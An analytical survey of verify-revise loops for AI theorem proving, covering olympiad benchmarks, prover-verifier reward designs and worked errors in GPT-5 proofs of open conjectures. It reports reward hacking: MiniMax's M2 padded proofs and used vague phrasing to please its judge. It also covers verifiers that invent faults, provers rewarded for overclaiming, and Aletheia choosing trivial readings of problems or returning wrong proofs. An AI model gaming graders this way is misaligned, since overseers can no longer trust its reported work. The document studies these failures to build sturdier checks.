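Competitions are a good way to compare one base model's marks with and without the loop, because the problems are new each year, the answers are proofs, and graders use a common scale. The IMO, for example, has six problems worth seven points each. In a fair comparison, both versions get similar amounts of computation, the graders did not build the system, and the model cannot have seen the solutions before. Most published comparisons meet only one or two of these conditions.

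### Three models at the 2025 IMO

Huang and Yang ran their pipeline on the 2025 IMO with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 as base models. With each model, it solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. They took their baseline from MathArena, a project that tests language models on new mathematics competitions. MathArena used best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 32, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose the one it considered best, and human judges graded that one.

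| Base model | Best of 32 | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7% for the loop. That is 36 of 42 points, so it seems to include one point for problem 6.

They say the comparison isolates the contribution of their pipeline, but it does so only for the pipeline as a whole, which differs from best-of-32 in several ways. Its prompts stress rigour, the model gets a second reasoning budget to continue its first draft, the model uses error reports to revise its proof, and a solution must pass five checks. Some of the gain may also come from better selection, because a model in the baseline test could write a correct proof but choose a wrong one.

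It is unclear which method used more computation. An accepted solution takes at least seven calls to the model (a draft, a second pass and five checks), far fewer than 32 drafts. But Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, and their results section doesn't give the number. A problem that the loop solves in one run out of fifty therefore counts as much as one that it solves every time. In their first experiments, they told Gemini to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. It later solved both without these hints, but with more computation.

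MathArena's judges graded only the baseline. Huang and Yang's main evidence for the loop is the proofs themselves, which they print word for word. Readers can check the proofs, which is better than having only a score, but no outside graders marked them.

Contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems, probably explains little of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, and the pipeline had no web search. GPT-5 came out afterwards, but Huang and Yang argue that any contamination would have raised its baseline too. It might have raised the score with the loop more than the baseline, since a loop gives a model more chances to reconstruct a partly memorized solution. However, the two older models solved the same five problems.

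The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer, although the true minimum is 2,112. The proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

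The three models got identical scores partly because of how hard the exam's problems were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates the problems that Gemini Deep Think solved at the 2025 IMO between 5 and 25 on an informal scale of olympiad difficulty. Deep Think had already solved a USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem rated 30. The IMO thus had five problems within reach of the best systems and one well beyond them, so systems of quite different strength could get the same score.

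### An outside test on university problems

MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's public code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC). According to Huang and Yang, the loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which corresponds to 92nd place.

This is better evidence than the IMO result. Another group ran the test, and the competition took place after Huang and Yang released their code, so they could not have adjusted their prompts to its problems. However, the loop was compared only with the base model alone, which used less computation. Best-of-32 selection might have closed some of the gap.

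The same code and model earned only 24.8% of the points in Luong and colleagues' test on hard IMO-style problems. Gemini's performance without the loop probably explains much of the difference. It could already earn more than half of the IMC points alone, so the loop had many correct or nearly correct drafts to work with. Grok-4 fits this explanation less well, because it scored 21.4% alone and solved five problems with the loop, but it is hard to say how reliably it did so without knowing the number of runs.

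### Training one model to write and check

Huang and Yang used commercial models and changed only the instructions. Shao and colleagues instead trained DeepSeekMath-V2 as both prover and verifier with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the verifier's prediction, the reward was

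*R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if it invents the faults it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second checker that judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its score, *R*_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

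*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

where *R*_score is the term 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| from before. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied these quality scores, however, and the training had rewarded the verifier for pleasing it, so outside experts might have seen less improvement.

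The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. Its reward is

*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z).

Here *R*_Y is the score the verifier gives the proof, and *R*_Z measures how accurately the prover assesses its own proof. *R*_Z is again a product of two factors: how close the prover's score is to the verifier's, and the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. The table works out some cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

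| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A worthless proof earns nothing unless the prover rates it worthless. Suppose a proof is correct with probability *q* and worthless otherwise. Under the same assumption about the meta-verifier, a claim of 1 earns an average *R*_Z of *q*, and a claim of 0 earns 1 − *q*. Claiming success therefore earns more whenever *q* is above one half, even if the prover is far from certain. A loop that stops the first time the prover gives itself a perfect score could stop on many wrong proofs, which is a good reason to require separate checks.

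As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. In the last two stages of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with a vote. The verifier wrote many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every report that claimed a fault. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reports had given it, or a score of 1 if no report of a fault was confirmed. The researchers sent unclear cases to human experts or dropped them from the data.

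The competition runs used the largest search, in which each revision starts from one of the 64 best proofs and one report on it. For a single problem, the full 16 iterations produce more than 8,000 proofs and, with 64 reports on each, more than half a million reports.

Experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. At China's 2024 national olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The model came out in November 2025, when solutions to all three competitions had been public for months, so contamination is possible. These scores come from the trained model and the full search together, so the loop's contribution is unknown.

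Some of the training rules suit competitions better than research. For example, the verifier cannot give full marks to a proof that cites a result from a paper without also proving it. Contestants can usually meet this requirement, but research mathematicians often can't.

### A stricter verifier and a population of proofs

The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model to write, check and repair proofs, and built a search called MaxProof around it. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO, both enough for gold.

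A blog post on the same system, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, explains why the company made its training verifier so strict. With the previous model, M2, a single judge had scored each proof against a marking scheme. The scores rose during training, but a separate scorer found that the share of proofs with a high training score and little merit had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs had nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Most now had headings such as "Step 1" and a section called "Verification", and at difficult points the model wrote phrases like "it can be shown". The model had learned to write in ways that raised the judge's scores without improving the proofs, which is known as reward hacking.

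For M3, MiniMax put four layers between a proof and its reward:

1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long ones.
2. A model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that style has less influence.
3. Three differently configured verifiers score it. They use two different models, and some see a marking scheme while others must find the errors unaided.
4. The proof receives the lowest of their scores.

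The system rejects more correct proofs as a result, and training takes longer. MiniMax tolerates both drawbacks because reinforcement learning steers a model towards whatever wrong proofs the verifier accepts.

M3 also learned to act as a verifier, with the reward

*R* = 0.7 *R*_error + 0.3 *R*_verdict.

*R*_error measures how well the faults the model reports match those the strict verifier found, and *R*_verdict measures whether the model reaches the same overall verdict. Both this formula and the product that Shao and colleagues used in training discourage guessing the verdict without reading the proof, but the product is stricter. It gives zero to a correct verdict with invented faults, which can still earn 0.3 under this formula.

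MiniMax trained M3 to repair proofs using the model's own faulty proofs. M3 wrote several revisions of each one in response to the verifier's report, and MiniMax used only the revisions rated "no errors" or "minor gaps" as training examples.

In a typical setting, the search starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. In each round, it picks four promising and varied proofs, and the model revises each one twice, once by making local repairs and once by rewriting the proof with a new approach. The prompts include short summaries of other attempts so the model can learn from their failures. The search ends early once two proofs have passed all their checks, because the verifier might wrongly accept a single proof. Otherwise it ends after ten rounds, and a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons picks the final proof. The search produces at most 112 proofs per problem, far fewer than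 Shao and colleagues' search.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the final scores. *Generate, Critique, Repair*, an Engineer's Codex page labelled as an AI summary, gives M3's single-attempt scores as 27 points on the IMO and 26 on the USAMO. If those figures are right, the whole search added 8 and 10 points. Only part of that gain came from revision, because the first 32 proofs already included full-score solutions to some problems, according to MiniMax, and choosing well among them would have brought some of the gain. The best proof in the pool kept improving over the rounds, especially on problems without a good first draft, but the tournament sometimes failed to choose it.

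### Revising drafts or only selecting them

A system can also write many proofs and choose among them without sending error reports back. Nomos, a system from 2025, works this way. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a specially trained model that writes proofs in parallel, scores them and consolidates them, and credits it with top results on the 2025 Putnam. So a system can do very well in a competition without feedback-based revision. Testing whether revision would have helped further would require running the same model with and without revision.

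Moshkov and colleagues come closer to this with their own system, which uses three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained on worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning. More than half of the 414,890 worked examples teach verification. The reinforcement learning mostly follows Shao and colleagues but drops the reward for self-assessment, changing its weight from 0.24 to 0 and the other reward's weight from 0.76 to 1.

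In the first round, the three versions write 384 proofs of a problem. The two specially trained versions each check every proof eight times, and the loop accepts a proof only if it gets full marks on all 16 checks. If no proof passes, the loop sends up to 16 of the best proofs, with their error reports, back for 192 revisions. The loop runs for at most eight rounds.

The test used 30 olympiad problems, 20 of them new and unpublished. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the results. In the table, a problem scores zero until the loop accepts a proof of it.

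| After round | Reinforcement-learning version alone | All three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 accepted, 47 points | 13 accepted, 91 points |
| 2 | 12 accepted, 82 points | 23 accepted, 160 points |
| 3 | 16 accepted, 109 points | 24 accepted, 167 points |
| 8 | 23 accepted, 152 points | 25 accepted, 167 points |

The jump from 91 to 160 points after one round of revision overstates what revision adds. Many of the first 384 proofs were good but were for problems where the strict verifier had accepted no proof. If the program picks the best first-round proof for each problem, accepted or not, it already scores 158 of 210 points, compared with 188 after the full search. Revision and more careful final selection together therefore added about 30 points.

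Those 30 points took additional computation, up to 1,344 further attempts on a problem that the loop never solved. But more fresh drafts would probably have added much less. Doubling the first-round attempts of the reinforcement-learning version from 128 to 256 raised its total only from 135 to 139 points. Using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts by the version trained on worked examples raised it to 159, because the two versions tended to solve different problems. The loop's gain is the best evidence that revision can improve on best-of-*n* at competition level, though Moshkov and colleagues did not compare the two using equal computation, and using a variety of provers mattered at least as much as revision.

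The rule of 16 perfect checks is very strict. In an audit of 300 proofs, mostly difficult cases, it accepted only 23 of the correct proofs (19%) and 2 of the wrong ones (about 1%). Requiring only 14 perfect checks would have accepted about 50 correct proofs, but also about 30 wrong ones. The loop can tolerate the stricter rule because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the prover can still improve it and the program can still submit it.

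Moshkov and colleagues tried giving the prover material from other proofs, as MaxProof does, and revising from several proofs at once. Such changes sometimes sped up the early rounds but did not raise the final score. Discarding weak candidates aggressively could even do harm, because some of them later led to correct proofs.

The system then officially took part in the 2026 IMO, which removes the concerns about contamination and the lack of outside grading. It worked in ordinary mathematical language, with no tools or internet access, and official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff.

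| Problem | Points | Round of the submitted proof | Tokens used to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 million |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 million |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 million |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million |

First drafts earned 22 of the 30 points, and revised proofs earned the other 8, almost all on problem 2. To win gold without revision, the system would have needed nearly full marks on that problem. All four proofs that the verifier accepted received full marks.

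On problems 3 and 6, where the loop accepted nothing, both the system's verifier and the separate panel of models scored the system's best proofs higher than the official graders did. Models from different companies may therefore overrate the same proofs, so the scores on the 30 test problems could be somewhat too high. The search on problem 6 continued after the competition. In round 8, more than eight hours in, it found a better proof, which human graders unofficially gave 4 of 7 points. Those three extra points took another 610 million tokens, nearly as many as the system had needed to find all six of its submitted proofs.

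### The IMO in 2026

At the 2024 IMO, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for Google DeepMind's systems, which then ran for two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025). In 2025, Gemini Deep Think worked from the official problem statements and finished within the 4.5-hour time limit. By the 2026 competition, the strongest models could solve all six problems without a verify-revise loop.

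Zhang and colleagues tested four models on the 2026 problems. In the baseline, a single Codex session worked towards the goal. Their system, Humanize Olympiad Agents, adds an independent reviewer, a collection of useful lemmas and a trusted program that checks the final proof. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts a formal proof of it.

| Base model | Single session | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
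| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had no room to improve, while two of the three open models solved two more problems each. With only six problems, a difference of two could be partly luck. The longer runs also used more computation than a single session, and the lemma collection may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated these effects or ruled out contamination. Because every proof had to be in Lean, the improvement may reflect better formalization as much as better mathematics.

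Small models now reach scores that would have been notable in 2025. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the software company Cline, reports that Qwen 3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 16 points on the 2026 IMO for 23 cents. That equals the median human contestant's score and what GPT-5 earned in 2025 with the best of 32 attempts. The IMO is now too easy to show how much a loop helps the strongest models, so measuring that requires harder problems.

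## What happened when a simple loop was set on open conjectures?

Open conjectures are a harder test than competitions, partly because there is no official solution to grade the answers against. Le Duc and Liberti ran their GPT-5 loop on Cohen's 66 conjectures, and it accepted a proof or a refutation for 22. By November 2025 they were warning readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, and two of the proofs they print contain errors a reader can find by hand.

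### The 22 results

Most of the conjectures carry a property of the primes over to the cyclic numbers, which include all the primes. About 28.5 million numbers below 100 million are cyclic, compared with 5.8 million that are prime. Because cyclic numbers are so much more common, many of the conjectures are easier than the versions for primes. In 2025 nobody knew whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but Pomerance proved the corresponding statement for cyclic numbers after seeing a draft of Cohen's paper.

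The loop produced 17 proofs and 5 refutations. Pomerance had already settled five of these conjectures. For the 17 that were open, the loop produced 13 proofs and 4 refutations. Le Duc and Liberti, who are not specialists in this field, also recorded their own opinion of each argument.

| Their judgement | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a Lean certificate | 6, 9, 17, 41 |
| Correct, no certificate yet | 20, 32, 42, 47, 54, 56, 59, 60, 61 |
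| Wrong, with a Lean certificate | 14 |
| Wrong, no certificate | 35 |
| No judgement yet | 3, 36, 37, 50, 51, 52, 53 |

An earlier paper, *Conjectures About Cyclic Numbers* (Le Duc, September 2025), stated more confidently that it settled the same 22 conjectures, with GPT-5 assisting in every proof. These proofs are probably early output of the same system.

A sound proof from September may still show less than a specialist can. The GPT-5 proof on pairs of cyclic numbers that differ by 2 shows that there are at least some constant times *x*/(log *x*)² such pairs up to *x*. Pomerance gives a formula for the number of pairs, and the GPT-5 bound becomes a vanishing fraction of that number as *x* grows. The GPT-5 proof counts only pairs in which neither number has a prime factor below a fixed power of *x*. Pomerance's proof uses an idea that goes back to Paul Erdős's 1948 work, that only the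 primes up to about log log *x* matter.

By November, Le Duc and Liberti had also narrowed some of their claims. Conjecture 6 says that there is a cyclic number between any two consecutive squares, *n*² and (*n* + 1)². Their September proof covers all sufficiently large *n*, and they wrote that the remaining cases "are checked directly". But they never worked out how large *n* must be, so nobody could know which cases to check. Cohen's calculations reach *n* = 9,998. In the November version, they concede that the threshold is unknown and that the full conjecture is still open. The same is true of Conjecture 32.

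They still believed that their system was the first of its kind to resolve open conjectures from a mathematical paper. Part of their evidence was that they had asked ChatGPT for earlier examples and it replied, after 32 seconds, that there were none.

### An inequality the wrong way round

Conjecture 41 took the loop all 15 rounds, and Le Duc and Liberti print the accepted proof. Let *c*ₙ be the *n*-th cyclic number, so that the sequence starts 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. The conjecture says that for every positive integer *k*, once *n* is large enough,

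*c*ₙ^(1/(*n*+*k*)) > *c*ₙ₊₁^(1/(*n*+*k*+1)).

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on gaps, log *c*ₙ₊₁ − log *c*ₙ < log *c*ₙ/(*n* + *k*). The average gap between cyclic numbers near *x* is about 1.78 *L*(*x*), where *L*(*x*) = log log log *x* grows extremely slowly and is only about 1.7 when *x* is 10¹⁰⁰. The conjecture therefore allows gaps up to roughly log *x* times the average.

The proof starts from a formula by the mathematician Paul Pollack for *C*(*x*), the number of cyclic numbers up to *x*. The formula has a margin of error, and the proof uses its lower edge, a smooth increasing function *F* that never exceeds *C*. The argument then goes as follows:

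1. Let *y* = *c*ₙ. Then *C*(*y*) = *n*, so *F*(*y*) is at most *n*.
2. Choose Δ so that *F*(*y* + Δ) = *n* + 1. Since *C* is at least as large as *F*, the next cyclic number is at most Δ away.
3. By the mean value theorem, *F*(*y* + Δ) − *F*(*y*) equals Δ times the slope of *F* at some point in between.
4. The left side is at least 1, so Δ is at most 1 divided by that slope.

Step 4 has the inequality backwards. A car that covers at least one kilometre at 50 km/h has been driving for at least 1/50 of an hour, not at most. An upper limit on Δ requires an upper limit on how far *F* has to climb, but *F*(*y*) may be far below *n*. Pollack's formula only limits the shortfall to a constant times *y*/*L*(*y*)⁴, so the argument shows that the gap is at most a constant times *y*/*L*(*y*)³, which is much too weak.

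The proof instead concludes that every gap is at most 4 × 1.78 *L*(*c*ₙ) for large *n*, which means that no gap exceeds four times the average. This is false. If the square of a prime *p* divides *n*, then *p* divides both *n* and φ(*n*), so *n* isn't cyclic. Even numbers above 2 aren't cyclic either. Three consecutive odd numbers with square factors therefore give seven numbers in a row that are not cyclic:

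- 3573 = 9 × 397
- 3575 = 25 × 143
- 3577 = 49 × 73

The cyclic numbers on either side are 3571 and 3579, a gap of 8. The same construction works with any number of primes, because the Chinese remainder theorem lets us choose a number's remainders modulo 9, 25, 49 and so on all at once. With all 30 odd primes up to 127, it gives 61 consecutive numbers, none of them cyclic, starting somewhere below 10⁹⁷. For numbers of that size, the proof's limit on gaps would be 12.

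The growth rates refute the claim about "large *n*", which one example could not do. With *k* primes, the run has 2*k* + 1 numbers and starts below twice the square of the primes' product. The triple logarithm of that bound grows only about as fast as log log *k*, so the run length eventually exceeds any constant multiple of that logarithm.

This leaves Conjecture 41 open. The gaps from the construction grow roughly like log *x*/log log *x*, well within what the conjecture allows. Near 10⁹⁷, the conjecture would allow gaps of up to about 670, while the construction gives 62.

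The strength of the bound should also have raised suspicion. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, Cohen and John Campbell had shown only that the gap after *c*ₙ becomes small compared with √*p*ₙ log *p*ₙ, where *p*ₙ is the *n*-th prime. A limit of a few times *L*(*c*ₙ) would have been far stronger, yet the proof derived it in half a page from a counting formula.

### What a counting formula cannot prove

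A second test shows that no repair of step 4 could have completed the proof. The proof uses only Pollack's formula to limit the gaps between cyclic numbers. Suppose we delete all the cyclic numbers between *n*² and (*n* + 1)² for *n* = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Up to *x*, this removes at most 4√*x* numbers, far less than the formula's margin of error, so the formula still holds for the numbers that remain. But they now have gaps of about 2√*x*, and the inequality in Conjecture 41 fails at those gaps. The formula alone therefore cannot prove the inequality.

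The September proof of Conjecture 9 fails the same test. The conjecture gives a formula for how many cyclic numbers lie between consecutive squares. The proof derives it from Pollack's formula and a theorem cited from a textbook on slowly varying functions. The thinned-out set also satisfies Pollack's formula, but it has no members between some pairs of consecutive squares. So the cited theorem can't justify the step, whatever its exact statement.

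Conjecture 17 says that for large *n*, there are at least *k* primes between *n*² − *n* and *n*², and at least *k* more between *n*² and *n*² + *n*. This would prove Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between consecutive squares, for all large *n*. According to Cohen, Legendre's conjecture was still unproved in 2025. The loop accepted a proof of Conjecture 17 in the first round.

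Le Duc's September proof relies on a known theorem about primes in short intervals but misquotes it. In the proof's version, for large *x*, the number of primes between *x* − *y* and *x* is more than *y*/(100 log *x*) for every length *y* up to *x*^(23/42). With *y* = 1, this would mean that every large whole number is prime. The real theorem requires *y* to be at least *x*^(23/42), so it doesn't apply to the intervals in Conjecture 17, whose length *n* is only about *x*^(1/2).

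### How a wrong proof got a certificate

Le Duc and Liberti list Conjectures 9, 17 and 41 as both correct and certified. But the certificates may not cover every proof step, because Le Duc and Liberti let Codex enter steps from the web as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

If the loop's proofs of Conjectures 9 and 17 were the September ones, both errors are in how the proof uses a published theorem, which is the part the shortcut leaves unchecked. The September proof of Conjecture 17 reverses the condition on *y*. An axiom with the same reversal would be false, and the certificate would be worthless.

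The certificate for Conjecture 41 is harder to explain, because the wrong step is ordinary algebra rather than a quoted result, and Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of it. The false limit on gaps, or something that implies it, may have been added as an axiom. Or the formal statement may differ from the conjecture, and the person comparing them missed this. The Lean code might also contain a different, valid proof, but that seems unlikely, since it would need a far stronger limit on gaps than Cohen and Campbell could get from the Riemann hypothesis. Listing the axioms behind each certificate, rather than just a "yes" in a table, would help to decide between these explanations.

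### A correct refutation that misses the point

The loop also refuted Conjecture 59 in the first round. Le Duc and Liberti consider the refutation formally correct but say it would satisfy no mathematician, because it deals with one of finitely many exceptions and doesn't address the claim about large numbers.

A related conjecture shows the difference. It says that *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) is always greater than *c*ₙ₊₁^(1/(*n*+1)), except when *n* is 1, 2, 3 or 5. If someone left out the exceptions, *n* = 1 would refute the statement, since 1 is less than √2. The refutation would be correct, but it would require only a small change in the wording. Mathematicians want to know whether the inequality holds from some point on.

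The loop's verifier cannot flag this problem because it is instructed to look for flaws in the proof, and here there are none. A count of "settled" conjectures therefore mixes results of very different value. Four of the five refutations came in the first round.

### Conjectures that the system wrote itself

Le Duc and Liberti also built a "research mode" that takes only a topic as input. Additional GPT-5 instances search the literature, propose conjectures and select the ones that look open. The loop then tries to settle them.

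| Topic | Conjectures | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 14 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| The 1-2-3 conjecture in graph theory | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Sphere packing | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

"Proved" and "refuted" here mean only that the loop accepted an argument. When the paper appeared, neither Lean nor experts in the three subjects had checked any of these arguments.

Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill. From *x*ₙ it moves to *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − η∇*f*(*x*ₙ), where ∇*f* is the gradient (the slope, if there is only one variable) and η is the step size. An implicit version uses the gradient at the new point instead, *z*ₙ₊₁ = *z*ₙ − η∇*f*(*z*ₙ₊₁). The printed theorem concerns the average of the two function values,

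*a*ₙ = ½(*f*(*x*ₙ) + *f*(*z*ₙ)).

It claims that for every convex differentiable *f*, every step size and any two starting points, the sequence *a*ₙ is convex. For a falling sequence, this means each drop is no larger than the one before.

The proof uses the Bregman divergence *D*(*u*, *v*) = *f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*) − ⟨∇*f*(*v*), *u* − *v*⟩, which measures how far *f* at *u* lies above the tangent at *v*. It's never negative when *f* is convex. The proof then states this identity:

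*D*(*a*, *b*) − *D*(*b*, *c*) = *D*(*a*, *c*) − ⟨∇*f*(*b*) − ∇*f*(*c*), *a* − *b*⟩.

The minus sign on the left should be a plus. For *f*(*x*) = *x*², the divergence is (*u* − *v*)². With *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the printed left side is 1 − 1 = 0 and the right side is 2. With a plus, both sides are 2.

The proof works because the wrong sign turns the change between successive drops into a sum of four nonnegative terms. With the correct sign, the sum also includes −2*D*(*x*ₙ₊₁, *x*ₙ) and −2*D*(*z*ₙ₊₁, *z*ₙ₊₂), so it may be negative.

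The theorem also contradicts a result the system had listed as known before it started. According to that result, ordinary gradient descent can have a non-convex sequence of values when η is between 1.75/*L* and 2/*L*, where *L* is now a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the implicit sequence starts at the lowest point, it stays there and adds only a constant to the average. The theorem would then imply that ordinary gradient descent always has a convex sequence.

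For an explicit example, take the function with *f*(0) = 0 and the following slope:

- *x* for *x* up to 4
- 4 for *x* between 4 and 7.2
- *x* − 3.2 for *x* above 7.2

The slope never changes faster than *x* does, so *L* = 1. With η = 1.8 and *x*₀ = −9, gradient descent moves to 7.2 and then to 0. The values of *f* are 40.5, 20.8 and 0, so the second drop (20.8) is larger than the first (19.7). Setting *z*₀ = 0 halves both drops, and the theorem fails.

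The system's original conjecture, number 13 on its list, was narrower. It required both sequences to start at the same point and η to be at most 2/*L*. The example above doesn't refute it, because there the starting points differ. But the same function does refute it if both sequences start at −45. The implicit sequence quickly approaches the lowest point, and ordinary gradient descent then repeats nearly the same jump as before:

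| Step | *x*ₙ | *f*(*x*ₙ) | *z*ₙ | *f*(*z*ₙ) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8.99 | 40.37 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 20.32 |
| 5 | 7.19 | 20.75 | −0.26 | 0.03 | 10.39 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average drops by 9.93 and then by 10.39. So in this case the proof is wrong and the conjecture is also false, but it took a separate counterexample to disprove the conjecture.

The printed proof on sphere packing has a gap at its most important step. It needs a lattice (a regular grid of points) that gives a dense packing and leaves no large holes. The proof cites a 2025 theorem by Bo'az Klartag and "standard normalizations" for this, but the theorem, as the paper quotes it, guarantees only the density and does not limit the size of the holes.

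The printed graph theory result holds up better. It concerns ways of giving every edge of a network a weight of 1, 2 or 3 so that the weights at any two points joined by an edge add up to different totals. The 1-2-3 conjecture says that this is possible in every network without an isolated edge. Le Duc and Liberti had picked that conjecture before realizing that somebody had proved it in 2024. The system produced the conjecture that in large, well-connected networks, you can get from any valid weighting to any other by changing one edge at a time, keeping every weighting along the way valid.

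The loop's refutation uses networks of triangles whose edges have weights 1, 2 and 3. These edges add 3, 4 and 5 to the triangle's three corners, and the edges between triangles, all of weight 2, add the same amount to every corner. Changing any single edge gives two corners of some triangle the same total. Raising the edge of weight 1 to 2, for example, changes 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 5 and 5. No single change therefore turns this weighting into another valid one. The weighting is also valid if the edges between triangles all have weight 1 instead, so there are two valid weightings with no path between them. The argument appears to be sound.

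This success is modest because the system was refuting its own guess. Le Duc and Liberti suspect that GPT-5 inferred most of these graph conjectures from the literature instead of finding them there, which would explain why nine of the eleven were refuted.

They also seem to have misread the refutation. In both the refutation and the system's list of conjectures, *R*₃(*G*) is the network of valid weightings, in which each step changes the weight of one edge. Their notes instead define it as a graph made by replacing every point of *G* with three copies, and in a footnote they wonder why the proof doesn't specify how to connect the copies. If the person comparing the Lean statement with the original relies on this definition, they could reject a faithful translation or approve a wrong one.

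## What have such loops proved at research level?

Mathematicians have checked the research results of Google DeepMind's Aletheia and Peking University's Rethlas more closely than those of any other loop. Both have proved new theorems, mostly lemmas and answers to lesser-known open questions. The loop's contribution is hard to separate from that of the models inside it, which improved quickly over the same months.

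### Aletheia's papers

Aletheia's best-known result is a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had worked out some of these constants but had no general method. An earlier Gemini model then solved one special family, and the mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and used it. Aletheia later determined the constants in general, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field the three did not know well. According to Feng and colleagues, nobody intervened in the mathematics. People wrote the final text, on the principle that authors are responsible for everything in a paper.

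In other papers, Aletheia did part of the work. For one on independent sets (sets of points in a network with no two joined by an edge), it suggested the overall strategy. Two mathematicians turned this into a rigorous proof, in places keeping only Aletheia's statements and writing new proofs for them. For a paper on an algorithm's running time, Aletheia found a sharper bound than the mathematicians or the other models had.

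Feng and colleagues rate the eigenweights paper as publishable research but not a major advance. They also say that several of these papers grew out of unplanned successes in a wider test, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of the research problems in that test.

### 700 Erdős problems

A study of Paul Erdős's problems gives a less selective picture. Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In December 2025, Aletheia attempted all 700 that the site then listed as open, and mathematicians graded its answers.

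| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that the loop returned | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, in full or in part | 4 |

The loop returned wrong proofs for 137 problems and nothing for 488, so when it failed to find a correct proof, it returned a wrong one more than a fifth of the time. Only 31.5% of its solutions were correct here, compared with more than 82% on the PhD-level exercises described earlier. The loop used a newer base model for those exercises, but they were also easier.

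Another 50 solutions were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. In a made-up example, a problem asks for three equally spaced numbers from a set but doesn't say that they must be different. The answer 5, 5, 5 would then fit the wording but be trivial. Feng and colleagues found that when a statement is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. A verifier that interprets the statement the same way would find no error.

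For five of the 13 remaining solutions, Aletheia cited an answer already in the literature. It produced four more itself, but mathematicians later found earlier solutions to those problems. One was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered another.

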